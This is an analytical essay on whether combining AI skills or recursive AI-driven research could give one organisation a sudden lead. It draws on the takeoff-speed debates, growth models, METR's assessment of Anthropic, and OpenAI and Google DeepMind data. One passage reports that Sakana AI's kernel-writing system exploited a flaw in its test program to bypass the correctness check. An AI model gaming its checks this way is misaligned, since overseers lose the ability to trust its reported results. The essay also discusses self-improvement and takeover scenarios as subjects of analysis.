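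A company may also have to reorganise before it can use the last skill. AT&T, the American telephone company, employed operators to connect calls by hand and took nearly a century to replace them with machines. Feigenbaum and Gross found that call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business. Automation began only after AT&T adapted the firm and the technology to each other, and even then was profitable only in larger markets. AI agents can probably reorganise their work faster than a telephone company, but a system designed around a human expert may still need redesigning when AI replaces the expert.

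### Thresholds in what the work is worth

A skill's value might jump even if the skill itself improves smoothly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which could get slightly better every year until one can reach the next island. It answers this "payoff threshold" argument with the same point it makes about guns, that the cost of reaching a valuable threshold uses up most of the gain. It adds that thresholds in general don't explain why AI should jump more than other technologies.

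AI Impacts finds weak the argument that a jump could occur because AI competes with people, who do most of the world's valuable work. On this argument, a machine's value might rise from little to a great deal as it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. But people vary widely in skill, so a translation model would become better than a poor translator long before it became better than an excellent one. How AI compares with people also differs between tasks. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to be nearly equal in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

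Imas and colleagues' model suggests that whether AI replaces human specialists gradually or suddenly depends on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one scenario, a firm employs both, and the AI's coding and writing skills rise gradually from 3 to 3.4. The number of human specialists in the firm falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) and reaches zero when the AI's skills are at about 3.3. In another scenario, people and AI work in separate firms, and the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when the AI firms become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

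Who does the work can change suddenly without a sudden change in how much gets done. When AI firms overtake human ones, the two produce at the same cost, so customers would hardly notice. A company that can choose between an old method and a new one will use whichever works better. If both methods improve smoothly, the company's performance won't jump when it switches, although it may start to rise much faster.

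In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a related conclusion for jobs in which the quality of one task multiplies the quality of the others. Even if the machines improve smoothly, companies may automate in large steps and may have to automate several tasks together, partly because automating one task gives the worker more time for the rest.

Suppose a worker does two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and total output is the product of the two qualities. Half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it at a quality of 1, so output equals the machine's quality. The machine is worth using as soon as its quality passes 0.25, although the worker was doing the same task at 0.5. If the machine's quality rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the company goes from automating nothing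 to automating the whole task, and output rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

Bigger gains are possible when the missing skill lies in the middle of a process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without a person. If AI can do every step of the battery work except the fifth, a person has to take over after step 4 and hand the work back before step 6. An AI that learns step 5 saves the time spent on that step and on both handovers. In this model, productivity rises unevenly as AI improves, so some advances would look much more important than others of the same technical size.

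### Does a slightly worse version come first?

The most influential general argument against a jump comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will normally build the worse version first. If a slightly worse AI is also nearly as useful, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems arrive. He defined a slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would still be far faster growth than today's.

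Christiano also argued that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy. Its investors would have made enormous profits in the meantime. A company that waits for the final version therefore gives a competitor the chance to profit first from a weaker one.

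Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually come first but denies that they need be nearly as useful. In a debate with Paul Christiano published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, he argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability (MIRI, 2021; Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He notes that an almost-working nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first working one but produced hardly any power, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

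Yudkowsky's example of a threshold is the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, and grows if they lead to 1,001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave like this. Coordination in Imas and colleagues' model has a similar threshold at 1, but that threshold governs the size of firms, not growth over time.

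The chain reaction illustrates a threshold well but is less convincing as an example of a surprise. After 100 generations, the growing reaction has only about 22% more neutrons than the dying one. The growing reaction becomes overwhelming within seconds because neutron generations are extremely short. If each round of AI improvement took months, people would have time to notice the growth and copy the improvements.

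Yudkowsky's example of AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of Google DeepMind's protein model, is more relevant to combining skills. He says its performance shocked researchers in the field, even though most of its ingredients probably had precedents elsewhere in AI. In his view, only DeepMind knew how to put them together. If he is right, the missing skill was knowing how to combine the ingredients, and rivals couldn't get it by hiring a person or buying a tool. But AlphaFold 2 combined ideas within one specialist model, so it doesn't show that joining a protein model to a maths model and a coding model would have a similar effect.

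The two men disagree most about human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built on nearly the same plan as ours, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. Developers would therefore look for general ability early and accept a weak form of it. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still shows what is possible. Somewhere among the possible designs, he says, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

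He does not identify the missing piece in AI. The online post *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* suggests that it might be skill at learning how to learn. A small initial difference in this skill could become enormous over time. This is plausible, but a difference that builds up over time would give observers some warning, unless the AI learned very quickly.

Christiano expected coding tools to improve gradually, from "crappy coding assistants" to "slightly less crappy coding assistants", and to speed up programming considerably before anything more extreme happened. He thinks a jump depends on whether the first version of a technology appears before or after the technology would be a very big deal, and that it usually appears before. He also thinks jumps are easier in neglected fields. A single well-funded team could leap ahead at the board game Go because few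 others had spent much on it, but an AI industry spending enormous sums would already have tried most of the promising ideas.

Christiano has been right about coding so far. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether OpenAI's Codex was useful at all. Coding assistants have since improved through many releases, and people have found them valuable at each stage. Yudkowsky could accept this and still expect a jump later. He argues that useful early products are evidence only that some weaker versions make money, and that the final step could be far larger than earlier ones.

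Christiano later proposed a rough test of the dispute in *paulfchristiano's shortform*. If AI takes off from a small project, general AI systems might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year just beforehand, a range of six factors of ten. He expected revenue to reach about $1 billion in 2023, which would already rule out two of the six. Revenue has since gone well past $10 billion, which rules out at least one more. This growth counts against the idea that AI would have little economic effect until the last ingredient arrived, but it doesn't show how large the next step will be.

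### The assumptions that decide it

Whether adding the last missing skill causes a jump depends largely on whether a partial version of that skill is useful. An AI that handles a robot correctly half the time is already helpful if somebody can check its work, so Christiano's argument for gradual progress applies. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump applies to skills that are useless below some threshold, just as a nuclear reactor slightly below its threshold can't sustain a chain reaction. Most of the skills that today's combined systems lack seem to be useful even when partial. Experiments on tool use, teamwork and tasks that need two skills at once produce many middling scores, which developers can raise gradually.

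Adding the last missing skill is also less likely to cause a jump if people can already supply that skill. A mathematician can check a proof that a model can't, but no human manager could direct 10,000 agents minute by minute. Coordination on that scale is therefore more likely to cause a jump than most individual skills, particularly if it improves enough that larger teams become more efficient.

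Christiano's argument about investment and AI Impacts' reply about guns share a weakness, since both assume that companies know what is missing. If everyone can see that unreliable agents are the bottleneck, every company will work on making them more reliable, and none is likely to make the whole improvement in one step. But one company might think an ingredient is important when the others do not, and a good record of gradual progress on known problems is only weak evidence against that.

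The coordination threshold is easier to watch for. Imas and colleagues suggest testing how output grows with the number of identical copies while each copy gets the same computing power. If the exponent relating output to the number of copies rose from about 0.6 to 0.7 and then 0.8 in successive models, outsiders would have some warning that very large teams were about to become much more valuable, unless a laboratory kept its best models and test results to itself.

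## Can AI systems that improve one another pull one organisation ahead?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool in his essay "Fund UberTool?", which opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The company owns a set of tools useful for improving each other, and it privately spends millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements for its own developers. It reveals itself only when its costs have fallen so far that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success.

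An AI company could try something similar by using its coding model to write faster training software, which might make it cheaper to train a chip-design model. Chips designed by that model could then be used to train a better coding model. Hanson thought that such loops worked best when they were short and each tool strongly helped the next, but that their gains usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three such loops in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

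AI companies now use their AI systems to speed up the development of better ones. Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because its staff use AI in their research. There is much less evidence that the gain comes from combining AI systems from different fields, since coding ability could explain most of it.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson's main objection to UberTool is that Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, already tried something close to it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people understood so early what computers would be used for, and Engelbart had a skilled team working on his plan for years.

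Engelbart's team then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) notes that its tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software on a trip to the future would have helped much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI systems should be able to take over the world if Engelbart couldn't do it with his tools.

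Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He uses "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster, but not much better at inventing the next mouse. An AI that becomes better at AI research can do the next round of research itself. Yudkowsky thinks this difference explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

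Engelbart was right that computers would help people design better computers. But the whole computer industry shared this feedback loop, so no single company ended up in charge of the world.

Hanson's point about small insights is weaker now than it was in 2008, because a company can run its own large group of AI agents to build tools. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day. But they may find fewer useful small improvements than thousands of outside users would, since agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things.

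### Two tools that improve each other

A simple model shows how the strength of each link affects the loop. Suppose tool A is a coding agent and tool B designs computer chips. In each period, B improves by a times A's current level, and A improves by b times B's current level. Once the two have settled into a steady pattern, both grow at the same rate:

growth per period = √(a × b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the rate is √0.01, or 10%. If A starts at a level of 1 and B at 2, A gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and B gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Each improves by 10%, and does so again in the next period.

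The coding agent helps the chip designer a lot, but better chips help the coding agent only a little, and this weak link, b, slows both tools. If b were also 0.2, growth would be 20% instead of 10%. If b were zero, the coding agent would never improve, and the chip designer would gain the same 0.2 each period instead of growing faster over time. Adding 0.05 to the weak link raises growth from 10% to about 14%, while adding 0.05 to the strong link raises it to only about 11%.

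A loop puts a company ahead only if it is stronger than its rivals' loops. If two companies start level and one grows by 10% per period while the other grows by 8%, the first is 44% ahead after 20 periods. If both grow by 10%, they stay level.

### When growth speeds up

The two-tool model assumes that improvements never get harder to find. Economists who study AI research usually drop this assumption and use a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.

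Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes is therefore:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, which the AI does twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

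| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 34 | 96 | 272 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 3.6 | 12 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

In 2025 Forethought, the research group where Tom Davidson works, gave a central estimate for r of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That implies growth would speed up, but not very abruptly. In the table, four doublings at the central estimate take about 41 months instead of 48. At the top of the range they take 26 months, and at the bottom the loop soon becomes very slow, so the estimate doesn't settle whether growth would speed up.

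The value of r could also change, and it should eventually fall as researchers use up the available improvements. Past data are an imperfect guide to r because the laboratories' computing power was growing at the same time as their research effort, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

The threshold of 1 also applies only if AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling software efficiency won't double the amount of research. If each doubling of efficiency raises the amount of research by only 41%, it takes two doublings to double the research, and growth speeds up only when r is above 2. At Forethought's central estimate of r, each doubling would then take the company longer than the last.

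### Limits on computing and experiments

AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what happens, and each experiment uses chips. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

The constant-elasticity formula used for combining skills can also describe research done with labour and computing power. Suppose both start at 1 and AI raises labour to 100. If ρ is −1, research output only doubles, and no further increase in labour would take it past 2. If ρ is close to 0, so that labour can more easily stand in for computing power, output rises tenfold. Better researchers might make up for some of the shortage of computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models and catching bugs before a long training run. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large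 ones, and researchers can only find this out by training a large model.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in one week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, and that more AI researchers would have had to wait too.

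Buying more chips creates a second loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for the computing power to train still better models. According to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This loop makes UberTool's plan hard to carry out, because a company that hides its best tools until it can dominate every industry has nothing to sell in the meantime, while a competitor that sells its models can afford more chips.

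### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of a loop that crosses fields. It uses Gemini to write programs, and some of those programs have made Gemini cheaper to train. Its makers reported three such improvements in 2025:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
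- A faster kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on an AI chip, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A simpler arithmetic circuit, which engineers checked and included in the design of a future Google chip, did the same calculations with fewer parts.

When one AI system improves another's training, a large gain in one part of the process can have only a small effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, so it took about 19% less time to run. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that total. A 100-day training run would finish one day earlier.

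In the two-tool model, a 1% return link from AlphaEvolve to Gemini is very weak. If Gemini improved AlphaEvolve at a rate of 0.2 and AlphaEvolve improved Gemini at 0.01, both would grow by about 4.5% per period. These rates are only illustrative, because the reported savings were single improvements and nobody knows how often AlphaEvolve can find more. The savings were still valuable, since 0.7% of Google's computing resources is a lot of machines. Automated searches also took days to do tuning that had taken engineers weeks or longer.

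AlphaEvolve made the kernel faster by finding a better way to divide large multiplications into blocks that suited Google's chips. Separately, in its work in mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such numbers. AI training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, but this discovery didn't produce the 1% saving, so it wasn't part of the same loop.

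AlphaEvolve found savings in data centres, AI training and chips, but it used much the same skill for all three. Each time, it wrote something like a program and ran it through an automatic test.

Automatic tests can also make a loop look stronger than it is. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system for writing kernels and said that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual ones. Outsiders then found that some of them were not fast at all. The system had exploited a flaw in the test program to avoid the check for correct answers, and Sakana had to revise its results. A company that used such kernels in its next training run would have lost time.

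### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

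The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. By AI Impacts' formula, it is a discontinuity of 0.9 years, far below the group's ten-year minimum but large for an industry in which rivals are often a few months apart.

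The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic was pulling away from other developers, but METR says it could also have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

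METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it at the time of the report, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the total speed-up was twofold and the effects of its causes add up, AI raised the pace by about 80% and everything else by about 20%. METR based its guess on interviews, surveys and internal data, not an experiment. An experiment would require taking AI away from some of Anthropic's research teams for several months, which would be very expensive.

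Researchers' own impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In METR's separate survey (2026) of people who use AI at work, the median participant reported working three times as fast but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people use AI to do many extra things that weren't worth doing before.

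Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to think about such claims. It compares Anthropic's AI with a hypothetical speedup in which the company's technical staff have no AI but do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. A true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued its AI as much as that speedup. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

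Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, looks at how much code the company produces. If coding took half of researchers' time and they couldn't speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double their output of useful code. A company whose code output rises much more than this must have sped up other work too, or be writing code it would once have considered a waste of time. Other METR staff disagree with his model, but it explains why lines of code are a poor measure of research.

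METR's estimate could also be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast. But automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress during the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if the trend simply continues, AI will be able to run its own improvement in less than a year. His forecast relies heavily on the absence of visible bottlenecks, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version.

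Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic sells its models, but it follows UberTool's plan in keeping the methods that speed up its research to itself.

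### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up the company's progress. In August 2026, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

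On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from its current ones. The policy allows either basis. The announcement therefore depends partly on a forecast that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic was not saying that its current models had already doubled the speed of research.

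### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI instead measures the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help. In the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

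The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and a Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give further figures from the same report:

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
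| Communicating results | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29 |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25 |

Trying a new idea might involve building a training environment, launching a run, monitoring it and writing new code to serve the finished model. If failures are unrelated and these averages apply, agents would complete all four steps without help about 2% of the time. In practice, a researcher steps in when an agent gets stuck, so OpenAI's agents save its researchers a great deal of time but are still a long way from running the loop alone.

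People also supply most of the main ideas. The Russian account reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

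OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of their team's computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. This is close to METR's figure for Anthropic, but it measures only the value of labour. If experiments are the bottleneck, research as a whole speeds up by less.

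OpenAI's version of the benchmark index shows the leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The periods and data differ, so we can't conclude that Anthropic has accelerated more than OpenAI. But both companies are using AI to speed up their research, so Anthropic's feedback loop gives it a growing lead only if it is stronger than OpenAI's.

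### Several fields or just coding?

Most of the measured acceleration seems to come from general models that are good at coding and using computers. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers mainly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also using them much more for technical help and monitoring training runs. These tasks differ, but they are all part of AI research, and none requires a protein model or a system for proving theorems. Todd also thinks that skill as a coding agent matters most for starting a feedback loop.

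The two-tool model can show what another field might add. Suppose a coding agent improves itself by 20% per period without any help. Now add the chip designer from before, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. The combined growth rate, where s is the coding agent's rate of self-improvement, is:

growth per period = [s + √(s² + 4 × a × b)] ÷ 2

This gives about 24%. The chip designer adds only four percentage points, but after ten periods of steady growth the company with both systems is 40% ahead of one with the coding agent alone. A second field can therefore make a large difference if its benefits keep feeding quickly into further improvements.

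Advances in most fields don't quickly lead to better AI systems. A better chip takes years to design, manufacture and install in large numbers. New mathematics might lead to a more efficient training method, but AlphaEvolve's example shows that a mathematical record doesn't automatically make training faster. A better protein model has almost no direct effect on AI research, though its owner might earn money from new drugs and spend it on chips. Coding is an exception, because researchers can use an improvement in their next experiment on the same day.

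The balance could change as coding agents improve. Once they write nearly all research code well, more coding skill will add little, and the bottleneck may be the design of experiments, the supply of chips or the choice of ideas. A company with a strong chip team or unusually good mathematical models might then gain more from them than it does now. A laboratory could measure this by giving one group of researchers a coding agent and another the same agent with access to its maths and chip-design systems, then comparing how much computing power each group needed to train an equally good model.

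## Does breadth within one organisation help?

Breadth helps a company when its teams can share things that don't run out, such as training methods, but hurts when they compete for chips and senior researchers. Google DeepMind runs a wider range of AI projects than its main rivals, and within a year its best model went from first place to well behind several competitors and back to first. Its leads were small and short, and it has so far combined mostly methods, not finished systems.

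### What an owner can do that a customer can't

An organisation can orchestrate AI systems it doesn't own, but it needs the specialist models' weights to merge them and the teacher model's output probabilities for standard distillation. Suppliers of private models don't hand over the weights, and they often give customers only the finished text, without the probabilities.

A model's text contains much less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose a maths specialist gives the next token a 60% chance of being a plus and a 40% chance of being a minus. Its owner can read both numbers at once. A customer who sees only the chosen token would have to sample that token about 100 times to estimate the 60% to within ten percentage points, and the same is true at every position in the answer. Customers can still train a model on the text, if the supplier's terms allow it, but they learn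 less from each answer.

An owner can also reuse software from its training environments, which supply the practice tasks and automatic checkers that reinforcement learning needs. If one team has built a secure virtual computer where a coding agent can run programs, another team can use it to train an agent that analyses genetic data, though it has to write new tasks and a new checker. The owner can move chips between projects too, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

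Secrecy matters most for a sudden lead, because rivals won't copy a combination they don't know about. An owner can use an unreleased model while outsiders still use the previous one. Google DeepMind probably did this in autumn 2026, when its researchers used agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon to verify the encryption in the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reported on 11 November that the verification had taken four weeks. Google had announced Carbon just two weeks before that report, and at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity experts.

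### Economies of scope

Economists say there are economies of scope when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two separate firms could. John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the idea in *Economies of Scope* (1981). A common way to measure the saving is:

economies of scope = (cost of A alone + cost of B alone − cost of both together) ÷ cost of both together

Suppose a maths model costs $60 million to develop and a coding model costs $50 million, but one company can develop both for $90 million because they share training software. The saving is (60 + 50 − 90) ÷ 90, or 22%. If meetings, delays and disputes between the two teams add $30 million to the company's costs, the saving becomes −8%, and two separate companies would develop the models more cheaply.

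David Teece, in *Economies of scope and the scope of the enterprise* (1980), pointed out that such savings don't by themselves explain why one firm should own everything, because two firms could share the common input by contract. A single owner has an advantage when the input is hard to sell. Know-how is often hard to sell because much of it is in people's heads and a buyer can't judge it before seeing it.

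By this reasoning, owning AlphaFold gives Google less of an advantage than one might expect. Google DeepMind has published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, so a rival's agent can look up most of them as easily as Gemini can. It released the weights of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, only for academic research. But independent groups have since built their own versions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. A rival would find it harder to learn how to train such systems without hiring people who already know how.

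Ten teams can use the same training method at once, but they can't use the same chip. A company that divides its chips equally among five projects, including coding, gives coding 20% of them. To match the effort of a rival that gives coding 60%, it needs three times as many chips in total. Experts' time is limited too. In *Towards an economic theory of the multiproduct firm* (1982), Teece argued that a company that keeps sharing its know-how more widely will eventually overload the experts who have it.

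### What Gemini has taken from the Alpha systems

In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis predicted that AGI would depend on combining Gemini's "world models", AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised AI tools. A world model is a system's learned picture of how its surroundings behave. Gemini builds its picture from text, images, audio, video and code. AlphaGo is the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016. It learned plausible moves from human games, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself to reinforce the strategies that won. During a match, it looked ahead only along the most promising lines of play.

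Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, but does not say which. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it trained the version of Gemini Deep Think used at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad by reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Deep Think also explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. This loosely resembles AlphaGo's search, but none of these methods involves copying the weights of AlphaGo or AlphaProof into Gemini.

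AlphaProof has changed more than Gemini has. Google DeepMind trained the 2024 version specifically to write formal proofs. In AlphaProof Code, the system that verified Signal, agents running on the general-purpose Gemini model write the proofs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people and agents first specified exactly how the processor behaves and what the encryption should guarantee. The agents then wrote millions of lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, to show that the program on users' phones meets those guarantees. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the program, the system proved that the copy was insecure.

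This is the best example so far of Google combining two fields, because it required both programming and formal mathematics. For comparison, CompCert, a compiler with a similar kind of proof, took six years. But the work didn't depend on owning a separate specialist maths system. OpenAI's Astra also converted a long proof into a form a computer can check. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes the strongest current systems for research mathematics as typically "agentic harnesses", software that organises the work of AI models. Any company with a strong general model can build this software.

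In the natural sciences, the systems are still separate. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a map of the predicted effects of every single-letter change in human DNA, and WeatherNext 3, a weather model. Gemini can use such systems as tools, but using them doesn't make Gemini better at reasoning. AlphaEvolve's savings benefited Gemini directly, but they were small.

Google has also reported some transfer between media. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said training on text, images and video together had shown signs of "cross-pollination". If so, Google gained an advantage from training one broad model rather than from owning several narrow ones.

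### From first place to tenth and back

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score, gives a rough history of Google's position.

| Date | Google's leading model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First, 3 points ahead |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | First, 4 points ahead |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Outside the top 15, about 15 points behind |
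| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, 1 point ahead |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* called Gemini 3's three-point lead "the largest gap in a long time". OpenAI declared an internal "code red" as Gemini gained users. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the February model led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by four points at less than half the cost.

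Google then promised a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but missed that date and another in July. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded some candidates because they didn't improve enough on its smaller Flash models. Google's August position comes from a ranking by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and looks worse than it was because the ranking lists several variants of the same model. Among companies, Google was sixth or seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

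Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Carbon scored 59 in late October, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and GPT-6 Astra on 57. Three weeks later Neon scored 61 and came third, but it ranked first on a separate index of coding agents, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

Google's climb from tenth to first in under two months was mostly catching up, since Carbon beat its nearest rival by only one point. None of Google's leads on this index was large enough to keep it alone in first place for long.

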